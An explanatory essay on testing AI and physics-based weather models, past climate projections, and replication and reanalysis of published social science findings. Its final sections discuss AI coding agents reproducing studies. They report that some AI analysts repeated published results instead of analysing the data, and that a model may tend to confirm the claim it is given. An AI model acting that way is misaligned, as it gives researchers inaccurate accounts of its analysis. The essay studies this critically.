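The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three operational forecasting systems on 17 December 2025. One uses up to 99.7% less computing than its physics-based counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). Another, an AI ensemble, extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. The third combines AI and physics-based forecasts and was more accurate than either kind alone in initial tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The two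 kinds of model must therefore make partly different errors, which is a good reason to keep both.

Hurricane forecasters adopted AI quickly too. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. By early September 2026, the model's errors in predicting storm tracks five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than the centre's own, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The season's average is strong evidence of the model's accuracy. A single storm proves little, but in October the model also correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

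AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's physics model does, but it makes the storms too weak. Lowry reports that its intensity forecasts in 2025 were worse than a guess based on past averages. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. They already knew how strong those storms had been, so the correction still needs to be tested on new ones. It also doesn't yet cover the ensemble.

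As of 2026, ECMWF runs both AIFS and its physics model. It upgraded them together on 12 May and announced AIFS's first forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). AIFS works on a 31 km grid and the physics model on a 9 km one, and in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* ECMWF calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail. AIFS also starts from an analysis that the physics model helps to produce, so ECMWF had to retrain AIFS when that analysis changed in May. This dependence may not last, because DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* uses recent satellite data directly, and ECMWF has begun running an experimental system in real time that forecasts from observations without any analysis (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

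### Record heat

A neural network learns from past weather, so it might underestimate heat more extreme than any in its training data. The paper *GraphCast* (2022) tested forecasts of the hottest 2% of temperatures for each place and time of year, and found that its model did better than ECMWF's single forecast 5 and 10 days ahead but worse at 12 hours. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind worldwide. They concluded that AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat, and that physics-based models did better.

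Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute that comparison. Developers had trained most of the AI models to minimise squared error, which leads to forecasts like the 25 °C in the example of the cold front. ECMWF's single forecast instead describes one physically possible course of events and can reach 30 °C. Testing only on days when a heat record was broken therefore favours whichever forecast tends to predict higher temperatures. Someone who predicted a record every day would do very well on such a test, a problem meteorologists call the forecaster's dilemma.

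Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, including days without records. Three days ahead, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 21% on the Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities, and a newer DeepMind model, WeatherNext 2, beat it by 24%. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records lay above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, but only 9–21% lay above every member of an AI ensemble. A standard statistical correction to ECMWF's forecasts reduced their share to 9–16% but closed only part of the gap in Brier score.

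The result depended on which dataset the forecasts were scored against. Those figures come from ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained about 796,000 records, while ERA5 contained about 623,000. Only about 317,000 appeared in both. When the team scored the same forecasts against ERA5, much of the AI advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against data from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models led again, by 7–10% at three days ahead and 16–19% at three and a half. Even so, about half the station records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the AI ensembles.

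Station readings are the best of the three checks because no forecasting model produces them, and they show a smaller advantage for the AI ensembles than the headline figures do. A "record" in this study is less extreme than the word suggests. It means any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for a given place, month and hour, so several days in the same month can count, and the operational analysis contains about two such cases per grid cell in a single year. The study therefore counters the claim that AI ensembles are generally worse on unusual heat. It covers only one year and one variable, and does not show how they would perform on heat several degrees beyond any precedent, or on extreme rain.

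### Why a climate projection gets so few tests

Climate is the average and variability of weather over a long period, conventionally 30 years. A model can project climate without predicting the weather on individual days, just as anyone can say that next July will be warmer than next January without knowing when any storm will occur. The starting state of the atmosphere matters little after a few weeks. Over decades the main influence is forcing, a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases increase forcing, and particles from volcanoes and many chimneys reduce it.

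Thermometer records good enough to estimate a global average temperature begin around 1850. They cover five complete, non-overlapping 30-year periods, whereas forecasting centres score hundreds of weather forecasts every year. Researchers published the first computed time series of future temperatures around 1970, so only one full period and most of another can be used to test published projections. No one can repeat the experiment on a second Earth with less carbon dioxide, either.

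A projection also depends on assumptions about future emissions, which are shaped by economic growth, technology and politics. Climate modellers don't claim to predict these, so they calculate what would happen under several scenarios. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published a famous set of projections using a high-emissions scenario A, a middle scenario B that they called perhaps the most plausible, and a scenario C with drastic cuts. If actual emissions follow none of the scenarios, the projected temperatures can be wrong even though the climate model is right.

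### Past projections against the record

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, dealt with this problem by testing temperature and forcing together. They searched for old publications that projected both temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, and found 14 projections in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They compared each of the 17 projected trends after publication with five observational records, up to 2017 at the latest. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% uncertainty range for its difference from the observations included zero.

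On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 matched. Four projected too much warming and three too little. The team then calculated how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing, and did the same for the real world:

implied warming at doubled CO<sub>2</sub> = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ change in forcing)

The calculation uses 3.7 watts per square metre as the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If temperature rose by 0.5 °C while forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling would be 0.5 × 3.7, or 1.85 °C. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

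Hansen's scenario B shows why the correction matters. It overestimated warming by about 54%, and critics have often faulted it for this. But its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, chiefly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an excess of about a fifth, which was within the uncertainty.

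A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell matched the observed temperatures but failed once forcing was taken into account. It had matched because two errors happened to cancel. Like several models of its time, it ignored the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made it warm too fast, and it left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which made it warm too slowly.

The score of 14 out of 17 deserves less weight than 14 successes in 17 separate experiments would. All the projections were checked against the same few decades on one planet, and Hansen's three scenarios come from one model. Matching the observations is also easier over a short period, when the uncertainty is wide. Still, the early modellers published their projections when many people thought the world had been cooling, so they couldn't have fitted them to a warming trend. That makes this the best direct test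 climate models have had, and they did well. But it covers only the global average temperature, and a model that predicts that correctly can still be wrong about rainfall in India.

### Substitute checks, and the problem of tuning

Since few projections can be checked against later observations, modellers also test their models by simulating the past. In a hindcast, they give a model the known greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and solar changes since 1850 and see whether it reproduces the climate that followed. But they already know what that climate was, and this knowledge can shape the model. Its simplified formulas for clouds contain numbers that modellers can't derive exactly from physics, so they adjust, or tune, those numbers until the model behaves realistically. If they tuned the model to match the twentieth century's warming, reproducing that warming is only weak evidence that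 the model is accurate.

The objection is partly right, and some modellers say so. In 2020 Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology had deliberately adjusted the clouds in its model because the previous version warmed too much. Errors can also offset each other unintentionally. A model that responds too strongly to greenhouse gases can still match the record if it exaggerates the cooling effect of industrial haze.

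Defenders of the models reply that adjusting a few numbers can't make a model match observations everywhere. If the sun were causing the warming, the upper atmosphere should warm along with the surface. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface and cool the stratosphere, and later measurements found that pattern. Models also get some broad features right without tuning, such as faster warming over land than over the sea. This reply is convincing on the cause of the warming and its rough size. It is much weaker on whether doubling carbon dioxide brings 2.5 °C or 4 °C of warming, because tuning can hide that kind of difference.

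Ancient climates are useful for testing climate models because they differ far more from today's climate than the climate of 1900 did. At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the carbon dioxide concentration was about 190 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialisation. Evidence such as the chemistry of fossil shells suggests that the planet was about 5–7 °C colder than in pre-industrial times. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran CESM2, a leading American climate model with an unusually strong response to carbon dioxide, under ice-age conditions. The simulated planet cooled by more than 11 °C, so the model's response was probably too strong, a fault that the modern record had not clearly revealed. The check is rough because temperatures inferred from shells have their own errors and the ice sheets also affected the climate.

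Another approach, the emergent constraint, uses differences between models. Researchers look for something measurable today that correlates, across many models, with a response they can't yet measure. For example, models in which snow retreats quickly as spring warms also lose more snow as the climate warms. Comparing the models with the observed spring retreat then indicates which projections of snow loss are more reliable. This correlation has a clear physical reason, but someone who searches thousands of variables across a few dozen models will also find correlations by chance, and many of those models share code, so they aren't fully independent. In 2020, Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints on the strength of warming and found that most were weaker in the newer generation of models than in the older one.

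### Four decades of climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in global surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles into a new balance. Nobody can measure it directly, because the deep ocean would take many centuries to adjust. Even the successful projections constrain it only loosely, because they test warming before the climate reaches that balance. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, welcomed the study by Hausfather and colleagues but noted that sensitivity remained uncertain.

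In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The committee had results from only two groups of modellers.

| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
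| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | none given |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C |

After 34 years of research and an enormous increase in computing power, the range in 2013 was the same as Charney's. The main obstacle to narrowing it is low cloud, which reflects sunlight. If warming thins this cloud, the planet absorbs more energy and warms further, by an amount that differs between models. Uncertainty about the cooling effect of haze also makes it hard to infer the climate's sensitivity from the warming so far.

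The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity finally halved in 2021, mostly because researchers combined evidence from clouds and other physical processes, the warming since 1850, and ancient climates. The newest models alone didn't narrow it, since their sensitivities ran from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The IPCC judged that the true value had at least a 66% chance of being in its range, so a value outside it wouldn't be a great surprise. Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for about 4.8 °C, largely from ice-age evidence, but theirs is a minority view.

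Several claims hold anywhere in the range. The Earth's surface was about 1.1 °C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900, and human activity, mainly the release of greenhouse gases, caused essentially all of that warming. More carbon dioxide will cause more warming, and the warming will continue until net emissions fall to around zero. Extreme heat has become more frequent, and this trend will continue. Sea levels will keep rising for centuries. Scientists are much less sure how rainfall will change in particular regions, how fast the Antarctic ice sheet will shrink, and when, if ever, the Atlantic's overturning circulation might collapse.

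### What machine learning can be tested on

Machine-learned climate models run much faster than physics-based ones, but researchers have no more decades of observations with which to train and test them. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, can simulate about 1,500 years in a day of computing. Google's NeuralGCM combines conventional equations for large-scale air movement with a neural network for clouds and other small processes. Researchers can test such models on weather from years withheld from training, and check whether they reproduce the usual seasons, storms and year-to-year swings. They can also supply a model with recorded sea temperatures and compare its simulated atmosphere with the real one over several decades, although much of the simulated warming then comes from the sea temperatures supplied.

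Researchers can also test somewhat longer forecasts by comparing them with the weather that follows. ECMWF now issues experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*), so the wait for a result is at most six weeks.

No one has observations from a world 3 °C warmer than the pre-industrial one. A network trained to imitate a physics-based model can learn that model's version of such a world, and researchers can measure precisely how well it does so, but it will also copy the model's errors about clouds. When NeuralGCM's developers raised its sea temperatures by 1 or 2 °C, it responded much as physics-based models do. With a 4 °C increase, its simulated climate drifted, and the developers said that it doesn't extrapolate to substantially different climates.

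Researchers can get some idea of how far a network can go beyond its training by removing extreme events from the data and training it again, as Wessel and colleagues recommend. In a 2025 experiment, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from the training data of a weather model called FourCastNet. The retrained model failed to forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some of them there because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model projecting the climate of a much warmer planet has no comparable observations to learn from.

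## Replicating published social science

Psychologists can usually repeat a published study with new volunteers, but few did so until the 2010s, partly because journals preferred new findings. Large teams then began replicating published studies in batches to estimate how many would give the same result.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported its replications of 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Almost all the original studies had a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the replications had reproduced the original result, which is the figure Zimmer (2026) gives in *The New York Times*. Effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the original papers.

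The economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues followed with two smaller projects. In 2016 they reported repeating 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 (61%) replicated. In 2018 they did the same for 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals, and 13 (62%) replicated. With only 18 studies, the margin of error for the economics result is more than 20 percentage points either way, so it is weak evidence that economics is more reliable than psychology.

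### The SCORE replications

The largest project so far is part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for SCORE in the hope of rating the credibility of research automatically, and real replications were needed to test the ratings. Other SCORE teams reran original analyses or reanalysed the same data in different ways.

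The organisers randomly drew 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals across six disciplines, then made 1,500 eligible for replication. Each paper had to contain a positive result backed by a statistical test. The choice of which eligible papers to replicate was not random, because it depended on finding a team with the right expertise, enough money and suitable data. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims.

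Each team wrote a design and an analysis plan before it began. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, who included at least one of the original authors if any agreed. The reviewers judged whether the plan was a good-faith test of the claim. Such a test sometimes required changing the original procedure to suit a new setting. The team then preregistered the plan by filing a dated copy that it couldn't quietly alter later. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors hadn't used. The success rates were similar, at 48% with new data and 51% with existing data.

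The replications had a median sample of 545 people or other units, compared with 206 in the original studies, and a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the published size. If the published effect sizes had been right, nearly all the replications should have succeeded.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%, gave a significant result in the original direction. The rate is 49.3% when each paper counts once, so that a paper with two successes in three claims adds two thirds of a success. This rate is lower because papers with several tested claims did better than papers with one. Claims from the same paper often share data and so tend to succeed or fail together, which makes 49.3% the safer figure for a typical paper. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.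 The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measurements have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

| Discipline | Papers | Success rate | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
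| Business | 36 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Chance could easily have produced these differences between disciplines. Education had the highest rate, but that rate was based on only 13 papers and had a margin of error of about 26 points either way. Economics came last, contrary to what the earlier projects might have suggested. Psychology's rate was close to the average, although it has had most of the bad publicity.

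The Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project* extends the method to research on health behaviour, such as what people eat and whether they exercise. It covers papers from 2015 to 2024, and Library Learning Space reports that the project aimed for at least 60 replications of papers from six journals. Its current round uses existing datasets and pays $750 per replication. Teams had to report by 1 December 2026, and the centre planned to publish all the outcomes that month. The centre's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reported that 46% of the 41 replications completed by August had succeeded. With so few studies, the margin of error is about 15 points, so health research may be no less replicable than the fields in SCORE.

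### Thirteen ways to count a success

The SCORE team also applied twelve other criteria of success, and the success rate for papers ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Several criteria use a 95% confidence interval, a range around an estimate calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. The table shows seven of the thirteen criteria.

| Criterion | The replication succeeds if... | Success rate |
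|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two studies pooled show a significant effect in the original direction | 75% |
| Small telescopes | its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| Prediction interval | its effect is within the range expected from the original, allowing for chance in both studies | 51% |
| Significance | its effect is significant and in the original direction | 49% |
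| Original's interval | its effect is inside the original's confidence interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | its data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 36% |
| Replication's interval | the original effect is inside the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

Suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.30 in 100 people. One team repeats it with 600 people and finds 0.12. This result is significant, so the replication succeeds by the usual criterion. But its confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.20 and excludes 0.30, so it fails by the last criterion in the table. A second team, also with 600 people, finds only 0.05, which is not significant. But pooling its data with the original data gives a correlation of about 0.09, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the replication succeeds by meta-analysis.

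Meta-analysis gives the highest rate because it includes the original result, and the SCORE team had chosen only original results that were positive. Pooling is fair if nobody selected the original for being positive, which is rarely true of published work. The criterion at the bottom of the table is too strict because it treats the original estimate as exact, although the original sample was usually the smaller one. At the SCORE median sample sizes of 206 and 545, two flawless studies of the same effect would fail this criterion about 30% of the time. Van Aert and colleagues advise against using it.

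Judging a replication by whether its result is statistically significant can also miss small effects. In the analysis by van Aert and colleagues, the median replication had 556 people, which gives only about a 65% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1. They found that the criterion worked well for effects that small only when the replication had more than 2,000 people.

The methodologist Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to this collection of criteria, and especially to taking the median of the thirteen rates, 49.3%. He argues that the original researchers made a claim because their result passed a significance test, so a replication should show whether the same claim passes the same test on new data. Researchers also treat the size of an effect as part of the claim, so a replication should compare sizes too. The other criteria measure different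 things. He is right about the median, because it combines rates that measure different things and so has no clear meaning.

The other questions are still useful. Someone deciding whether to pay for a school programme wants the best estimate of its effect from all the evidence, whether or not the second study was significant. When van Aert and colleagues combined each original study with its replication, the combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. Depending on the method, they found evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs. So more than half of the published effects may well exist, but most are much smaller than the papers reported.

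The choice of criterion also makes it hard to compare projects. Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, examined 31 replication projects and found that rates varied widely both between projects and within them, depending on the criterion, and showed no overall improvement over time. They also found signs that projects were more likely to report rates based on overlapping confidence intervals when those rates were extreme, so the replication literature may itself have publication bias.

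### Why published effects shrink

Published effects can shrink on replication even if every researcher was honest and competent. Consider studies of a treatment whose true effect is d = 0.2, with 50 people in each of two groups. Chance makes the estimates vary around 0.2 with a standard error of √(2/50), which is also 0.2. A result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

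1.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.39

A study that estimates the effect correctly, at 0.2, is therefore not significant. Only estimates of about 0.39 or more are significant, so every significant result in the right direction is at least about double the true effect. These results average about 0.5, two and a half times the true effect. If journals publish mostly significant results, readers will see an effect of about 0.5 and never learn of the many studies that found less.

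About 17% of such studies reach significance. An exact repeat of one that did, with 50 new people in each group, has the same chance. If the repeat failed, that would be only weak evidence against the claim, which is true even though the published effect size is badly wrong.

Larger replications help less than their stated power suggests. A team that trusts a published effect of 0.5 and wants 80% power will recruit 64 people per group, but if the true effect is 0.2, its power is only about 20%, and it would need about 390 per group to reach 80%. Similarly, a SCORE replication with 99.6% power to detect 0.5 has only about 45% power to detect 0.2, and a study that just meets the health behaviour project's target of 90% power would have about 25%. The SCORE team allowed for some inflation by also calculating the power to detect three quarters of the published effect, which had a median of 94.5%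 for new data and 83.7% for existing data, but the median correlation fell by more than half.

The 55% success rate isn't enough to estimate how many of the claims were true, because the estimate also depends on the replications' real power. A false claim has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction. If the replications really had 99.6% power, a 55% success rate would imply that about 54% of the claims were true. If their real power was 65%, it would imply about 84%.

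Replication Index's *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences* uses a method called z-curve to estimate how many results would be significant again in exact repeats with the same sample size. The method bases its estimate on the strength of the original evidence and corrects for the selection of significant results. Across 222 results from the 2015 psychology project and SCORE, it predicted a success rate of 68%, but only 42% replicated. It also estimated that at most 6% of the original results were false positives, with an upper uncertainty limit of 26%.

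If those estimates are right, most of the failures came from real effects that were too small to detect, and selection explains only part of the shrinkage. The difference between 68% and 42% probably understates the true gap, since many replications had larger samples than the originals. However, z-curve relies on a model of how results were selected. If researchers also tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, the original evidence was weaker than it looks, and both estimates may be too optimistic.

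### Changed conditions and poor repeats

Another explanation is that the replications tested something different. No study can be repeated exactly, and the SCORE team gives the example of a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that showed people material about President Obama. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim, and the original paper may not specify which.

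Sometimes the world has clearly changed between a study and its replication. One of the original studies was about plumbing firms that chose names beginning with A or a number to come first in the yellow pages. By the time of the replication in 2020, customers were searching on Google.

Replication Index looked at 36 results with very strong original evidence, nearly all of which should have replicated. Two language models rated how closely each replication matched its original in population, materials, design, period and implementation. Of the 24 close matches, 21 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 others. This is weak evidence that differences between the studies help explain the failures, because the sample is small and the models worked from the replication reports, so the reported outcomes may have influenced their ratings.

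In about 10% of the papers in SCORE, the replication found a significant pattern opposite to the original, which is another sign that conditions mattered. Chance produces such a reversal for only about 2.5% of claims with no real effect, so most of the reversals must have another cause, such as a different population or a confounder in one of the datasets.

Poor design by the replicators looks like a smaller problem. In 2020, Many Labs 5 retested ten findings from the 2015 psychology project. The original researchers had not endorsed the 2015 replication plans for these findings, and nine of the ten had failed to replicate. Teams tested each finding with both the 2015 plan and a version revised after expert review. The revised plans produced effects that were hardly any larger. SCORE used expert review from the start, and its success rate was still about half.

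Changed conditions therefore make 55% too low an estimate of the share of claims that were right when and where the original researchers tested them. They matter less to someone who wants to use a finding now, because an effect that disappears in another country or ten years later is of limited use even if it was once real. The estimate also has an error in the other direction, because an unknown number of the 151 successes probably come from a confounder or a faulty questionnaire that both studies shared.

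### Which claims the teams tested

SCORE tested only positive results, so its replications were likely to find smaller effects on average. To estimate how strict this selection was, the team collected every claim from 200 papers and found that about 90% of the 3,066 claims were significant. Most of the selection for positive results must therefore have happened earlier, when researchers and journals decided what to publish.

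The 55% is therefore a rate for published positive claims, and it doesn't measure how often published findings of no effect would hold up. This is the useful rate for most readers, since positive claims are nearly all they see. It isn't the success rate of social science experiments in general, which include unpublished ones.

Selection by feasibility is harder to correct for. The teams completed replications of only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, leaving others out mainly because of time and cost. Psychology's share rose from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed ones, while the shares of education and political science fell. This shift barely changes the overall success rate, which is 49.8% instead of 49.3% when each discipline is weighted by its share of the original 3,900 papers.

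The larger doubt is about expensive studies within each discipline, such as a survey that follows families for twenty years. The SCORE team says they could plausibly be more reliable, because their samples are large, or less reliable, because nobody can afford to check them. The confidence interval of 49% to 61% accounts only for chance, so the uncertainty about all 3,900 papers is greater by an unknown amount. The sample also came from fairly prominent journals, and papers in less prominent ones might replicate more or less often.

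### What rate would be acceptable

Even an exact replication rate wouldn't show whether social science is in trouble, because nobody has said what the rate should be. In *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, Rubin objects on these grounds to the common description of SCORE's result as low. A field could get close to 100% by testing only what everyone already knows, but it would learn almost nothing. Researchers should expect many failures when they explore a new question and few when they are about to turn a finding into policy. Noah Haber, a SCORE author, wrote that he was still not sure how much the rates should bother anyone.

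Rubin suggests comparing the replication rate with what people expect. In six studies that asked researchers and others to predict replication results, the average predicted rate was about 63% and the average actual rate was about 50%. He doubts that a 13-point gap amounts to a crisis, and proposes teaching people to expect about half of findings to replicate. The SCORE team partly agrees, since it describes the problem more as overconfidence than as failure to replicate.

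Rubin doesn't dispute the 55% success rate, only the judgment that it is too low. He is right about the success rate, because the acceptable number of failures depends on what the research is for. His argument is less persuasive about effect sizes. Exploratory research can justify testing many ideas that fail, but it doesn't justify reporting the surviving effects at more than twice their real size. A school that adopts a teaching method because of a published effect of 0.5, and gets 0.2, has been misled even if the claim counts as replicated.

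## Many analysts, one dataset

A claim can fail a check before anyone collects new data. Researchers who test it on the same dataset often disagree, because each has to decide how to analyse the data.

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers one dataset on professional footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). Estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31.

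An analyst of these data first decides which players to include. Two raters had judged skin tone from photographs, but some players had no photograph, and the raters sometimes disagreed. The analyst then chooses control variables. Defenders and strikers foul in different ways, so an analyst may adjust for position, and perhaps also for the league or the player's height. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analyst also chooses a model, which may or may not allow for some referees being strict with everyone. Six decisions with four options each make 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, possible analyses, and many of them would look reasonable in a paper. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

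In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl objected that the question had been unclear. It could mean comparing all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned players, or comparing only those who are alike in other ways. When they specified which quantity to estimate, the results varied only within a narrow range.

### How often reanalyses agree

One dataset can't show how often analysts of the same data disagree. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, part of SCORE, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies. At least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data for each claim, and other researchers judged whether their statistics were appropriate. The project needed 507 analysts and several years.

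Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size, measured as Cohen's d, and 57% came within 0.20. The reanalysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of cases, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and reached the opposite conclusion in 2%.

The 34% sounds worse than it is. In a study with two groups of 100 people, d has a standard error of about 0.14 from sampling, so two analyses that differ by 0.06 are close compared with how much d might change in a new sample. The wider tolerance is too loose for small effects. If the published effect is 0.2, it counts any result from 0 to 0.4 as a match, including no effect.

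The disagreements about conclusions were probably concentrated in certain studies. If each reanalysis independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree in 22% of studies. In an earlier preprint, whose other figures differ slightly from the published ones, all the reanalysts supported the original claim in 34% of studies. So some published claims hold up better under reanalysis than others, but a reader who sees only the original analysis can't tell which.

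### Getting the published numbers back

Reproduction should be less noisy because it leaves the analyst few choices, but it requires the data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, another SCORE team, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), looked for the data behind 600 papers. According to the published version, data were available for only 144 papers (24%), and the team found source data to rebuild the dataset for 38 more.

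The team assessed 143 papers. It reproduced 53.6% of them precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, which for effect sizes meant within 15% of the original. It therefore confirmed the numbers at least roughly in about 105 of 600 papers. For most of the others, nobody could carry out the check or nobody finished it.

Papers reproduced more often when the team had the original code. In the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, 88% of papers with both data and code reproduced at least approximately, compared with 73% of those with data alone and 38% of those whose dataset the team had to rebuild. Data sharing varied greatly between fields, with authors making data available for 54% of papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

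AI agents also need the original code to reproduce results exactly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to recover 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents succeeded. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the numbers exactly, although they got the direction and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of the coefficients. The 2014 paper didn't explain, for instance, how its authors had treated the value 999,996 in the income data, which marked a missing answer. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) likewise traced most of their agents' errors to papers that described their methods incompletely.

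### Whether AI reanalysts just agree

Early chatbots were poor at this work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), which first circulated in 2025, reported an experiment in which human-only teams had a success rate 57 percentage points higher than teams that mostly let an AI lead. Coding agents have since done better. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers and concluded that they are becoming reliable at running established analyses when they have the data and code.

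Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, set a harder task. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies, but withheld the original code. The model wrote its own analysis five times for each study. For 11 studies it produced no usable effect size. In the other 169 it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its average effect size came within 0.05 of the original in only 24%. Human reanalysts had also worked on 82 of these studies:

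| Agreement with the original study | AI model | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The 95% could mean that the model reproduces studies better than people do. It could also mean that the model tends to confirm the claim it is given, or repeats the published result from its training data.

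The case that the model was more skilled than the human reanalysts is weak. The model did no better than they did at the wider tolerance, and the gap in conclusions is about ten studies. The model was also prompted to follow the paper's methods section, while the human reanalysts could choose their own approach. As one would expect, the model's effect sizes correlated better with the published ones (r = 0.46) than with the human reanalysts' (r = 0.11). If a published analysis was unusual, a human who departed from it may have come closer to the truth than a model that followed it.

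Memory doesn't seem to explain much of the result either. When the team asked the model about the papers without the data, it labelled 14 of the 180 as familiar but gave none of their effect sizes to within 0.20. Familiarity with a paper could still help it choose an analysis. Memory can also interfere in famous cases, since some of the AI analysts in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs repeated published findings instead of analysing the data.

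The model did not agree at a similar rate across all the studies, as it would if it had a general tendency to agree. It agreed with 80% of the claims overall and 95% of those in the comparison group, which implies that it agreed with only about 66% of the other 87. More of those studies lacked their original data, so the model had to use data from replications, in which many published effects shrink or vanish. The prompt also made little difference. The model reached the original conclusion in 82% of studies when told to expect the claim to hold up, and in 77% when told to be sceptical.

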